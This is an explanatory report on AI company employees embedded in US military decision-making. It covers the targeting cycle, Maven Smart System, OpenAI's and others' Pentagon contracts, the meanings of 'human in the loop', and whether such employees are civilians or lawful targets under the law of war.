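# AI company employees inside military decision-making: legal status, accountability and oversight value

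## How military targeting decisions are made and where company staff fit in

On 28 February 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced a deal to supply AI models to the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) for use on classified networks. The military may use the models for all lawful purposes, within three red lines: no mass surveillance inside the United States, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists four safeguards intended to enforce these limits. OpenAI runs a safety stack, a set of technical controls such as trained refusals and automatic classifiers. The models run in the cloud, not on drones or other devices in the field. The contract and existing law restrict how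 the models can be used. OpenAI also sends engineers with security clearances to help the government, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop".

An embedded employee is on a company's payroll but works day to day with a military unit or on its systems, on site or remotely. OpenAI presented its embedded employees as "additional assurance" against misuse. Whether they can provide it depends on which decision processes they take part in and what they may do there, and OpenAI did not specify either. The process with the most at stake is targeting, in which armed forces find a possible target, decide whether to attack it, strike, and check the result.

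### Who does what in a strike

The common US targeting manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), sets out a cycle of six phases. A commander sets objectives and priorities. Intelligence staff study the enemy and nominate targets, and targeting specialists work out which weapon or non-lethal means would have the intended effect on each target. The commander then approves, rejects or changes the target list. Units plan and carry out the missions, and analysts assess the results to inform the next cycle.

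This process is slow. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that for air strikes it takes 72 hours from a commander's guidance to the start of the flying day, with much of the target planning done in spreadsheets and slides. Targets found too late for the plan go through a quicker sequence that soldiers call the "kill chain": find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The team makes much the same checks but may have only minutes to do so.

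The U.S. Air Force reissued its targeting doctrine on 1 May 2026, with fifty revised definitions from the joint manual and new requirements on civilian harm, according to its *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026). The Pentagon approved a revised joint manual in April 2026 but has not released it. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a blog post by the software firm SoftwareSeni that relies on Bloomberg's reporting, says that under the revised manual commanders would no longer approve each engagement in advance. They would instead supervise AI recommendations and hold a veto, sometimes with only seconds to use it. The public cannot check this second-hand account against the manual. The 2018 edition remains the best public guide to who does what, though its approval step may already be weaker in practice.

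### The law that staff apply

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, divides people in armed conflict into combatants and civilians. Combatants are, roughly, members of the armed forces. They may fight, and the enemy may attack them. Everyone else is a civilian, and nobody may deliberately attack civilians except while they are taking a direct part in hostilities.

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object counts as a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. The U.S. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, in the edition before the May revision, uses the example of a home, which is protected until the enemy turns it into a command post or fighting position. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm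 to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. This judgment depends on what the attacker expected beforehand, so the number of civilians killed, even if it is zero, does not by itself determine whether a strike was lawful.

The third duty, precautions in attack, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose weapons and methods with a view to sparing civilians. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, including the time available. *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) argues that a force that shortens its own checking time by choosing an AI-enabled method cannot then use lack of time as an excuse. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a moratorium on AI-based targeting, and not every military lawyer would accept its reading, but the argument is directly relevant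 to software sold mainly on its speed.

Military forces must follow both the law and their rules of engagement, which are directives from their government and commanders that limit when and how they may fight.

### One truck, from detection to damage report

Suppose a drone films a truck carrying a rocket launcher as it drives into a warehouse at the edge of a town, thirty metres from occupied houses. The unit that receives the video uses Maven Smart System, Palantir software that puts many streams of military data on one map and supports each step from detecting a target to striking it. Palantir is the integrator, which means it builds other companies' models into the system the military uses. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 179 data sources in the version that US Central Command ran in 2024. Computer-vision models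 label objects in the imagery, and a language model answers questions and summarises documents. When CSIS wrote, the language model was still Anthropic's Claude, although a dispute over contract terms had already led President Trump to order federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

In the find step, an intelligence analyst has more video than anyone could watch, so a vision model goes over it first and draws yellow boxes around objects such as trucks. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's history of Maven, reports that more than half of the early detections were wrong. The models have improved since then. A language model can then pick out patterns across thousands of detections, for instance that trucks left a particular warehouse shortly before each of last week's rocket attacks. A company engineer affects this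 step through the tool's settings. If the engineer lowers the confidence a detection needs before it appears on screen, analysts will see more real launchers but also more delivery vans mistaken for launchers.

In the *fix and track* steps, the analyst has to establish what the truck is and exactly where it is, and sensors have to stay on it. If the sensors lose it, the analyst goes back a step or two. A language model could merge reports about two different trucks into one fluent summary, and the integrator's software could show a feed that looks live but is ten minutes late. An engineer who connected that feed may be the only person in the building who knows about the delay.

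Most of the legal work happens in the *target* step. Operations staff validate the target by checking that it fits the commander's guidance, that an attack would comply with the law and the rules of engagement, and that the warehouse is not on the no-strike list kept by intelligence staff. A military lawyer advises. A targeting officer picks a weapon and an aim point and estimates the damage to the houses. Then the commander, or an officer with delegated authority, decides whether to strike. For strikes planned days ahead, approval comes earlier and covers the whole target list, and the air commander delegates authority to engage to the crews.

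Maven can propose which aircraft or batteries to use and compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Human Rights Watch cites reports that US forces used Maven with Claude in the 2026 war with Iran to identify priority targets and help select munitions. In the warehouse case, a ranking that puts speed first might place a jet with a large bomb above a drone that has a small missile but is twenty minutes away. The commander can still choose the drone, but a Palantir engineer may have set the default order, and an engineer at the company that made the model may have written the standing instructions that determine whether a summary mentions the houses.

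At the engagement stage, Maven can automatically send the target data and the fire order to an artillery unit once a human approves, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe. Palantir staff told Janes, a defence-intelligence publisher, in May 2026 that the military can decide how far to automate the rest. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, has said that the same work once took eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Those people made copying errors, but they could also notice a wrong coordinate, and fewer people now see each coordinate before it reaches the artillery unit.

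In the assess phase, analysts study new imagery, estimate the damage and may recommend a second strike. If a language model summarizes the mission reports and omits a line about damage to houses, the commander starts the next round of targeting unaware of that damage. An engineer could find the omission in logs of the model's inputs and outputs, but only afterwards.

The company engineer approves nothing in this example and may never hear of the truck, but makes earlier choices that affect every target. OpenAI's red lines on autonomous weapons and machine decisions would not protect the people in the houses. A strike approved by a human does not cross those lines, even if the residents died because a summary left them out.

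### Four meanings of "in the loop"

In military usage, a "human in the loop" is normally someone who must consent before a weapon fires. The US directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise judgment over the use of force, according to The Cove, an Australian Army professional education website, while Britain asks for "appropriate human oversight". OpenAI applied the phrase "human in the loop" to its own staff. The phrase can describe at least four jobs with very different powers.

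Approving is the strongest. The person who approves can stop this strike, now, by saying no. In the US system that person is a commander or a delegate, and OpenAI did not claim the power for its employees. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the Iran campaign, wrote in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". How much such a decision is worth depends on the time and information behind it. One officer described to Manson a session of agreeing with Maven's algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study of how an Army corps developed Maven, found about twenty people doing targeting work that had taken more than two thousand in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Army leaders hoped to reach a thousand decisions an hour, choosing some targets and dismissing others. That is one every 3.6 seconds, or 72 seconds each if all twenty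 people decided alone and did nothing else. (The Iran campaign's more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours do not allow a similar sum, since staff may have prepared many of them long before.)

An adviser informs the person who approves a decision. The usual example is the military lawyer, whose objections a commander can overrule but has to hear first. An adviser's power therefore depends on being present, or on a call, before the decision is made. Company staff can become advisers without any change of title. If an officer asks an engineer whether the system's identification of a truck is reliable, the engineer's answer is advice on a strike. A milder case occurred in Maven's first deployment, in Somalia. Special operators found the algorithms useless and disconnected them, and a Maven contractor then worked with them until they found the tool helpful in some cases. Teaching people when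 to trust a tool affects the judgments they later make with it, for better or worse.

Forward-deployed engineers, a term Palantir made popular, are company engineers who work with the customer to install, adapt and run the software. They mostly act as maintainers. Probasco recounts that soldiers noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and told the developers, who quickly improved it. The corps worked in 90-day rounds of building, testing and feedback, with at least 21 companies taking part. A maintainer's power is broad but indirect. A good fix may prevent dozens of mistaken identifications without anyone counting them, but a maintainer cannot stop a particular strike without switching the tool off for everybody.

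Monitoring comes after use. Someone reviews users' prompts and the model's answers for forbidden uses, then tightens the controls or raises the alarm. People can read only a small fraction of this traffic. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that usage of Maven reached about 20 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, on one day of the Iran campaign. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, reading that day's traffic would take more than 100,000 people a full shift, though much of it is no doubt repetitive. Classifiers therefore have to sort the traffic first, and the human monitor sees what they flag. The job is getting harder as the Pentagon moves to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without a prompt for each step. A defence intelligence security official told Defense One that governing all of the agents spreading through the department would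 be nearly impossible.

OpenAI's wording suggests the last two jobs, maintenance and monitoring. The company said its safety researchers would "help improve systems over time" and that it would run and update classifiers to verify that nobody crosses the red lines. Its engineers "helping the government" might also advise, depending on where they work and who asks them questions. A monitor who spots a surveillance programme in its second week can do a great deal of good because the surveillance is still going on, whereas a strike on a warehouse is over before the logs reach anyone.

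## What AI company employees do inside military organisations

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026, just after the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic had collapsed over contract limits, and published its account the next day. It quoted the contract at some length on lawful use, weapons and surveillance, but described the staff only in the sentence about cleared engineers and safety researchers, which was in its own words rather than the contract's. Even so, OpenAI named the cleared staff, alongside the cloud-only deployment and the safety stack, as a reason its red lines would be easier to enforce than Anthropic's.

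After a public backlash over surveillance, OpenAI added an update on 2 March. The new contract language bars deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with commercially bought personal data. The Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported a day later that OpenAI and the Pentagon had not yet signed the new wording. OpenAI also said it would join a working group in which leaders of AI labs and cloud providers meet the Pentagon's policy and operational staff. The update added nothing about the embedded employees.

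OpenAI has not said how many people it will send, where they will work, what they will do, or what they may refuse or stop. The value of the safeguard depends on those details. The sentence OpenAI published could describe five engineers in a Washington office or fifty spread across the regional commands. It could also describe a safety researcher who can suspend a user's account or one who can only write to a manager in San Francisco. The Intercept (2026) complained in March that the company had released only snippets of the deal and was asking the public to trust it for the rest.

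### What the contract files add

A Freedom of Information Act lawsuit has since revealed some of the missing terms. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* draws on more than 400 pages of paperwork, much of it blacked out by the government, on the Pentagon's deals with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, the company that makes the Grok models. The deals date from the summer of 2025, and each is worth up to $200 million for prototypes in fields from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". The Pentagon was buying people's time from the start, since its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office said when it announced the awards that they would let the department draw on the companies' "technology and talent" (CDAO, 2025).

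OpenAI received its award a month before the joint announcement. The Pentagon's notice, reproduced in the contract database HigherGov, describes an other transaction agreement, a type of contract that falls outside most standard procurement rules. The work was to take place mainly in the Washington area, and the Pentagon initially committed just under $2 million of the possible $200 million. By then, OpenAI was offering government customers "hands-on support" along with its models.

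All four agreements provide for the companies and the Pentagon to share information with each other. The companies could receive test data for military uses and briefings on the Pentagon's "operational missions and threats" to guide what they build and release. In return, they would comment on the department's AI strategy and brief it on how their models perform and where the technology is heading. Google would also report on how adversaries use AI and teach seminars on responsible AI. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies would join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through how they would respond to an invented crisis.

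This work gives company staff gradual influence, though it doesn't put them near any particular strike. Suppose an engineer learns at a briefing that analysts have more intercepted radio messages than they can read. The company can then build a tool that sorts the messages by urgency, and a year later the tool's criteria for urgency will affect what every analyst reads first.

The companies also had to provide the Pentagon with "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", which means predicting what could go wrong with coming models. This is the nearest thing to a safety role for company staff in the 2025 terms that The Intercept describes. The exercises concern risks from the models, and the passages it quotes include no duty to look for misuse by the department. The forecasts are also only advice, which the Pentagon can ignore. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute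 and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess their own products, and that their forecasts so far have had little evidence behind them. She would rather rely on independent assessors. Her objection is fair, but developers know things about unreleased models that outsiders cannot.

The amendment of 27 February 2026, which took OpenAI's models onto classified networks, has OpenAI embed engineers to help government employees install and use the system. These engineers "can be deployed to warfighting support settings", including combatant commands and their service and theatre components. A combatant command is a headquarters that runs US operations in one region, such as Central Command in the Middle East, or performs one function worldwide, such as transport. Its components are the army, navy, air and other forces under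 it. In about eight months, the expected workplace had widened from the Washington area to include these headquarters. Whether OpenAI has sent anyone to them is not public.

The amendment also has a "System Oversight" section, which might well explain what the safety researchers do, but the government redacted all of it. The text under a heading about testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" is also missing. An earlier version, which OpenAI and the Pentagon call a draft, defines these as models with "minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). The released papers on Google and xAI contain no oversight section, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because the government had not yet handed over those companies' agreements for classified networks.

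It is also unclear from the published passages who directs the engineers. They are there to help government employees, which suggests that people at the command bring them problems. But OpenAI employs them, and the Pentagon's AI office holds the contract. OpenAI has advertised for a security-cleared "delivery lead" to hold regular progress reviews with that office and the units it supports, and to spot delays early. Most likely, the AI office sets milestones, OpenAI assigns people to meet them, and the host unit decides their daily work, in which case the engineers answer to three parties that all mainly want the system to work.

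### The jobs OpenAI advertises

Job notices are partly advertising, but they are decent evidence of duties because the company has to hire people who can perform them. OpenAI's *Forward Deployed Engineer, Gov* is a notice for engineers to "embed" with its most important government customers and lead complex deployments of its newest models. Simplify's *Forward Deployed Engineer*, a copy of the notice on a jobs site, says applicants need a Top Secret clearance and at least five years' experience. The engineers work three days a week in an OpenAI office and travel up to half the time, including to customers' sites, so they would visit a command often but not be based there.

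Other job notices are for more specialised work. OpenAI wants security engineers on site throughout a deployment to protect the installation from hackers. It also wants cyber engineers with experience of both attack and defence, who will turn "operational insights" from customers into feedback for the product and research teams, according to the notice for that post. These engineers could use the same channel to warn about misuse, depending on what they may legally take out of a classified building.

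OpenAI is seeking a delivery lead to work in the intelligence agencies' secure facilities. The March update rules out the Pentagon's own intelligence agencies for now, but others, such as the CIA, are outside the Pentagon. The delivery lead would also help write proposals and support "long-term IC [intelligence community] account growth". An employee who works inside a customer's organisation, and might be the first to notice something wrong there, would therefore also have to help sell that customer more.

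Like OpenAI, xAI has offered such staff. Its 2025 government package included forward-deployed engineering and cleared personnel, according to TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’*. Companies in this market commonly use embedded staff as a selling point, and OpenAI has also presented them as a safeguard.

### Palantir's engineers and the war with Iran

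At Palantir, forward-deployed engineers find out what slows the software's users down and build a fix on the company's platform within days or weeks. When several customers have the same need, the product team makes the fix a standard feature. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview by Hendrix (2026), Katrina Manson, the journalist who wrote the history of Maven, said that in its military work Palantir courted people on the front lines instead of senior officers, and often hired from the middle ranks.

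Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven day to day, spent hours at Palantir on Friday nights while several companies were competing to build the pilot of what became Maven Smart System. Critics later accused him of favouring Palantir. He denied it, and Manson understands that nobody upheld the complaint. Software that comes out of such a close relationship tends to fit the job, but it becomes hard to tell which choices the customer made and which the supplier made. Anthony King's 2025 book *AI, Automation, and War*, discussed in Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026), argues that writers on military AI have "fetishized" the technology and ignored how armed forces and technology companies organise themselves around it.

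The most detailed account of what a person embedded with users does comes from Maven's first deployment, in Somalia. The algorithms processed each frame of drone video separately, so their labels flickered on and off, and they labelled far too much. To win the analysts back, the project sent a contractor who knew drone footage and worked among them, in effect as free labour. Together they had to settle details such as whether the software should outline a person with a box or cover them with a blob, which might hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. Eventually an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom no analyst had noticed. The contractor maintained the tool, advised its users and did some of the screen-watching that armed forces have long hired contract imagery analysts to do.

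By the time of the war with Iran, which began on the day OpenAI published its post, Maven had spread to every US combatant command. CSIS estimates that it has roughly 80,000 users, extrapolating from 20,000 in May 2025. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the first day of the war had roughly 1,000 targets, more than double the opening pace of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, about 340 a day. The White House counted more than 2,000 command-and-control targets among them and called every target legitimate, but news media reported visible destruction of civilian sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

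It is uncertain how much the software contributed to this. Manson's reporting confirms that Central Command used Maven and Claude, but she told Hendrix that the first day's total "doesn't have to be because of AI". Central Command has said only that various AI tools cut some steps from days or hours to as little as seconds.

Even less is public about what the companies' employees did during the campaign. CSIS mentions no Palantir or Anthropic staff at Central Command. Claude had reached classified networks through a partnership the two companies announced in November 2024, and Maven's users worked with it inside Palantir's tools. On the first day of the war, an American strike killed more than a hundred Iranian schoolchildren. The Intercept recounts that when Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part, he did not know. Louis Mosley,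 who runs Palantir in Britain and Europe, called platforms like Maven "instrumental" to the campaign. According to NDTV, he told the BBC that a human always makes the final decision and that the military must remain responsible for how it uses the output.

Amodei's answer is less surprising given how the integrator and the model maker divide the work. The integrator's staff connect military data feeds to the model, set who may see what, build the screens and rankings, and determine which documents accompany a question to the model. The model maker's staff control training, refusals, the release of new versions and any classifiers the company runs. In the warehouse example, suppose a summary leaves out the occupied houses. A Palantir engineer could check whether the map layer showing the houses reached the model, and an Anthropic engineer could test whether the model tends to drop such details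 from long inputs. Finding the fault may take both engineers, but only the Palantir engineer has an everyday reason to be on site.

OpenAI's agreement brings a model maker closer to the user, because OpenAI runs the cloud service and the safety stack itself. But if its models enter Maven through Palantir's platform, Palantir will be between OpenAI's employees and the officers looking at the map. When CSIS wrote, it was unclear which company's models would join or replace Claude in Maven.

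Military demand for AI company employees is likely to grow. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, has said that connecting a model to classified systems takes "a lot of work" and that the department will never again depend on a single model. DW reported that in May 2026 the department signed agreements with seven companies for its classified networks, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. Its January 2026 strategy also calls for adopting frontier models within 30 days of release. Kane and Chaudhry object that the department has not expanded its own testing staff to match. In a model's first month, the people who understand it best work for the company that made it, so a military that adopts models this quickly will rely on them.

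### NATO's exercise and Transportation Command's own specialists

OpenAI has also helped soldiers outside the American chain of command. From 2 to 6 November 2026, participants in Crossed Swords, an exercise in Tallinn, built and tested AI agents for cyber operations. Tucker's *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (2026) reported that NATO operators did this "with help from OpenAI". The participants worked in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted cyber defenders, according to Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026). The exercise emphasised human oversight.

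OpenAI's help with Crossed Swords could have been engineers in the room, a support line or simply the accounts. *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026) describes what the participants built and mentions no OpenAI employee in Tallinn. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes the company's work with the alliance as protecting networks, which is narrower than the exercise's purpose. Crossed Swords also covered offensive cyber operations and their combination with physical ones, according to SecurityWeek's *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (2026). The case is good evidence that soldiers now build their own agents on a company's models, but poor evidence that the company's employees work inside military organisations.

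During the Iran war, US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo for the American armed forces, embedded its own specialists rather than a company's. Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, reports that the command's leaders moved data scientists and engineers from its analysis centre onto the floor of its global operations centre. They had previously worked in another building and received requests by email. On the floor, they could watch forces move and Iran counterattack on the same screens as the operators, who brought them problems as they arose.

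Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, wanted a first working version of each tool within 24 hours, followed by rounds of feedback and fixes. The team produced about 33 apps in the first two weeks, all inside Maven. One tool picked out and summarised incoming State Department cables that affected transport, such as those reporting that a country had restricted flights over its territory. Another took about 15 seconds to produce the commander's morning summary of what had moved and what was late, which had once taken four or five people hours.

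The specialists did the job of a forward-deployed engineer for a different employer, and the line of authority was clear. They worked for Samuelson, who worked for the commander. A force with trained people can therefore build its own workflows in wartime. It still depends on the supplier for the underlying platform, and Samuelson said that little else on the market matched Palantir's "ontology", the layer that ties data to real things such as aircraft and ports. CSIS describes a Palantir tool called Maven Logic that lets people make functions on top of language models without writing code, so more of this work may pass to soldiers.

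More than two new apps a day leaves little time for testing. The example is from logistics, where mistakes are easier to recover from than in targeting. If a morning summary misses a late cargo flight, somebody will probably notice when the cargo doesn't arrive, but if a tool omits a row of houses from a target file, the error may go uncorrected until after the strike.

### Six tasks and the evidence for them

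The table sorts the work of company staff by the four meanings of "in the loop". It omits approving because none of the published terms gives a company employee that power. The evidence is strongest where contracts, hiring notices and field accounts agree, and weakest where it is only a company's promise or a single episode.

| Task | Meaning of "in the loop" | Evidence that company staff do it |
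|---|---|---|
| Installing the system | Maintaining | Strong. The February amendment provides for it and OpenAI recruits for it. Actual postings are not public. |
| Tuning models and settings | Maintaining | Strong for Maven's computer vision, from Somalia and from Probasco's study of an Army corps. Thin for language models, where the government redacted the contract section on refining them. |
| Building workflows | Maintaining | Moderate. It is central to Palantir's method and to the engineers' role at OpenAI, but the best-documented wartime case, at Transportation Command, involved the command's own specialists. |
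| Troubleshooting during operations | Maintaining, and advising once an officer asks whether to trust the tool | Weak for 2026. The amendment allows engineers at combatant commands. The detailed example is still Somalia. |
| Interpreting outputs | Advising | Weak. The helper in Somalia came close to it. No contract passage that The Intercept quotes assigns it to company staff or forbids it. |
| Monitoring use | Monitoring | Weak. OpenAI has promised it, but the government redacted the whole section on system oversight. |

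## Whether embedded employees are civilians and when they may be attacked

Two employees of the same AI company can work in the same command centre and have different protection from attack. Suppose one installs an update while the other tells an officer, during a strike, what a blurred detection shows. Both are civilians, but on most readings of the law of war the enemy may deliberately attack the one advising the officer. Lawyers agree much less about the jobs between these two.

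### Why company staff are civilians

Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949, defines a civilian as anyone who does not belong to the armed forces or to a few other kinds of fighting group. Article 43 describes armed forces as organised forces, groups and units under a command that is responsible to a party to the conflict for its subordinates' conduct, with a disciplinary system that enforces the law of war. An engineer on OpenAI's payroll doesn't fit that description, even with a security clearance and a desk at Central Command, because the company hires, manages and dismisses the engineer.

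Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified the protocol, so its rules apply between them only where they are also customary law. Customary law comes from what states consistently do and accept as binding. It includes the ban on deliberately attacking civilians, but some of the detail below is disputed.

Schmitt (2004), in *Humanitarian Law and Direct Participation in Hostilities by Private Contractors*, examined for a Red Cross expert meeting the ways a contractor could become a combatant without enlisting, and found that almost none were available. A state can formally incorporate a person or group into its armed forces, but a services contract doesn't do that. The Third Geneva Convention also recognises independent militias that fight for a state, if they have a responsible commander, wear a distinctive sign, carry arms openly and obey the laws of war. AI company engineers don't meet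 these conditions because they don't wear a distinctive sign. If a government wants an employee to be a soldier, it can enlist that person, as the US Army has done by commissioning a few technology executives as reserve officers.

Melzer (2009), a legal adviser to the International Committee of the Red Cross, accepts in *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* that most contractors are civilians, but argues that they lose that status if they are given a "continuous combat function", a lasting job of taking part in the fighting. Most of the experts whom the Red Cross consulted went further. They thought that contractors whom a state authorises to fight on its behalf become members of its armed forces, even without paperwork.

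Under this argument, the enemy could attack an engineer with a permanent seat in a strike cell at any time, but the engineer would also gain a soldier's immunity from prosecution. A captor would have an obvious motive to accept that the engineer was a lawful target but deny the immunity.

### Capture and prosecution

Article 4A(4) of the Third Geneva Convention gives prisoner-of-war status to captured civilians who accompany armed forces, such as supply contractors, war correspondents and civilian members of military aircraft crews. The force they accompany must have authorised them and should issue them an identity card. The United States has a similar administrative category, "contractors authorized to accompany the force". Under the regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile, these contractors hold a letter of authorisation, work outside the United States in the direct vicinity of US forces,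 and are routinely located with them.

An OpenAI engineer posted to a headquarters in the Gulf could qualify as a person accompanying the armed forces, but one who supports it from San Francisco would not. A short visit is a doubtful case unless the Pentagon issues the letter.

Prisoner-of-war status entitles the holder to humane treatment and to release after active hostilities end. It does not confer combatant privilege, which is lawful combatants' immunity from prosecution for lawful acts of war. Suppose a strike on an ammunition depot kills enemy soldiers, and the enemy later captures the pilot and a company engineer who helped identify the depot. The captor may hold the pilot but may not try the pilot for murder. It may try the engineer under its ordinary criminal law if the engineer took a direct part in the attack, even though the attack was lawful and the engineer held a valid identity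 card.

Schmitt argues that taking part in hostilities without combatant privilege is not in itself a war crime. Two decisions from the 1940s, one by a US war crimes tribunal at Nuremberg and one by the US Supreme Court, support the opposite view, but Schmitt considers their reasoning flawed. Even if he is right, a captor could still charge the person with murder in its own courts.

Employees who are protected from attack can still be prosecuted. A model trainer who plays no part in strikes may have that protection, for example, but still face charges of aiding the enemy under another country's law. Staff who work remotely are more likely to be arrested on a trip abroad, perhaps years later, than captured on the battlefield.

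### The Red Cross's three tests

Under Article 51(3) of the protocol, civilians who take a direct part in hostilities lose their protection from attack, but only "for such time as" they do so. The protocol does not define direct participation. Between 2003 and 2008, the Red Cross held five meetings of 40 to 50 legal experts each to agree on a definition, but they could not. Schmitt, who took part, later wrote that a significant number of the experts asked the Red Cross to delete their names so that readers would not take their participation as support. The Guidance, which Melzer wrote, therefore gives only the Red Cross's own view and is not binding. Lawyers still commonly start from its three tests, all of which an act must meet for a civilian to lose protection.

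*Threshold of harm* means the act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people or destroy things that the law protects. Any amount of military harm is enough, and the harm need not occur. Someone who sends an artillery unit the position of enemy troops meets this test even if every shell misses.

*Direct causation* requires that the act cause the harm in one causal step. Designing weapons, making ammunition, supplying electricity and giving recruits general training are indirect because they only build up a side's ability to fight. But because attacks are usually team efforts, Melzer also counts an act that does harm only in combination with other people's acts, if it is an integral part of "a concrete and coordinated tactical operation" that directly causes the harm. In a drone attack, this covers the commander and the people who fly the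 aircraft, illuminate the target, collect data, control the missiles and relay the orders.

In Melzer's example, a civilian who drives shells to a gun firing at the front almost certainly takes a direct part in hostilities, while one who drives the same shells from a factory to a port does not. The enemy may attack the truck on its way to the port, but must count the driver's likely death as civilian harm when judging whether the attack is proportionate.

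An act has a *belligerent nexus* if its purpose is to support one side by harming the other. Because the test concerns the act's purpose, an engineer who privately opposes the war meets it like anyone else. Melzer makes an exception for people who are totally unaware of their part in the fighting, such as a driver who doesn't know there is a bomb in the van. Some staff at AI companies could be in a similar position, such as a developer who fixes a fault in document summaries without knowing that a targeting team reported it.

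### The broader American reading

The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* defines direct participation more broadly than the Red Cross's Guidance. Under the Manual, it can include acts that "effectively and substantially contribute" to an enemy's ability to conduct or sustain combat. *Crowdsourced War*, a 2025 law review article by Hathaway, Pe'er and Vera on civilians who join wars through phones and the internet, treats the Guidance and the Manual as the two ends of a range. Hathaway and colleagues read the Manual as covering some training and logistical support that the Red Cross would call indirect.

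The Manual also limits who may be attacked. Munitions workers far from the fighting keep their protection, and since July 2023 commanders have had to presume that a person is protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. But a note in the Manual quotes, as support, the view that the civilians who built the first atomic bomb were important enough to be lawful targets.

According to an Army law school text from 2000, which both Schmitt and Hathaway and colleagues cite, the enemy may target a contract technical adviser who works with soldiers every day to make a weapon system more effective. That description reasonably fits a forward-deployed engineer.

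American lawyers developed much of this approach after the attacks of 11 September 2001, with bomb-makers in mind. The law of war applies equally to both sides, so an enemy could use the Pentagon's reading to justify attacking the Pentagon's contractors, including software engineers. Hathaway and colleagues want the United States to reconsider the approach partly for that reason.

### Five workers

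The answers in this table are inferences from the texts. They are not court rulings, and a change in someone's duties could reverse them.

| Worker | Red Cross Guidance | Broader US reading | Contested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trainer at company headquarters | Protected | Probably protected | Little, unless the training is for a particular operation |
| Engineer maintaining a server | Protected | Probably protected during routine work | Yes, for urgent repairs during an operation |
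| Engineer tuning a target-ranking workflow for a current campaign | Protected, unless the tuning is for particular strikes | Probably a lawful target | Yes, strongly |
| Engineer interpreting outputs during a strike | Lawful target while doing so | Lawful target, perhaps for much longer | Only as to how long |
| Safety researcher reviewing logs afterwards | Protected | Probably protected | Little, unless the review feeds into live targeting |

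Training a general model is research and design. The same model may draft a hospital's letters, and its output has to pass through an integrator, an analyst and a commander before it contributes to any harm. The trainer could be directly participating in hostilities, however, if a commander planned a specific raid on a group of launchers and asked the trainer to adapt a vision model to recognise them for that raid. Melzer treats training people for a predetermined attack as part of the attack, and training a model for one seems no different.

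Schmitt reads direct participation broadly, but even he accepts that civilians doing routine maintenance near the front keep their protection. He does count preparing equipment for battle as direct participation, including fuelling aircraft, loading weapons and quickly repairing minor damage. Restarting a crashed server so that a waiting artillery battery can fire is similar. Hathaway and colleagues list emergency repairs to military communications among the activities that the broad view could cover. Under the Guidance, the engineer who restarts the server has probably only restored a capacity that others then use. But the server may itself be a lawful target, and an attack on it could kill the engineer without breaking the law. For most embedded staff, that is probably a greater danger than an attack aimed at them personally.

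The engineer who tunes a ranking is the hardest case. In the warehouse example, that engineer sets the order in which Maven offers weapons to the commander. The work looks like building capacity because the setting will apply to targets that nobody has found yet, and an officer will make a fresh choice each time. But choosing a weapon is a step in every strike, and the engineer is adjusting that step for this war against this enemy. Under the Guidance, the engineer should keep protection until the work concerns identifiable strikes, such as a change made because tonight's twelve launchers will move at dawn. Schmitt would probably disagree, since the 2004 paper generally counts planning how to use forces in a campaign as direct participation, though not planning their supplies.

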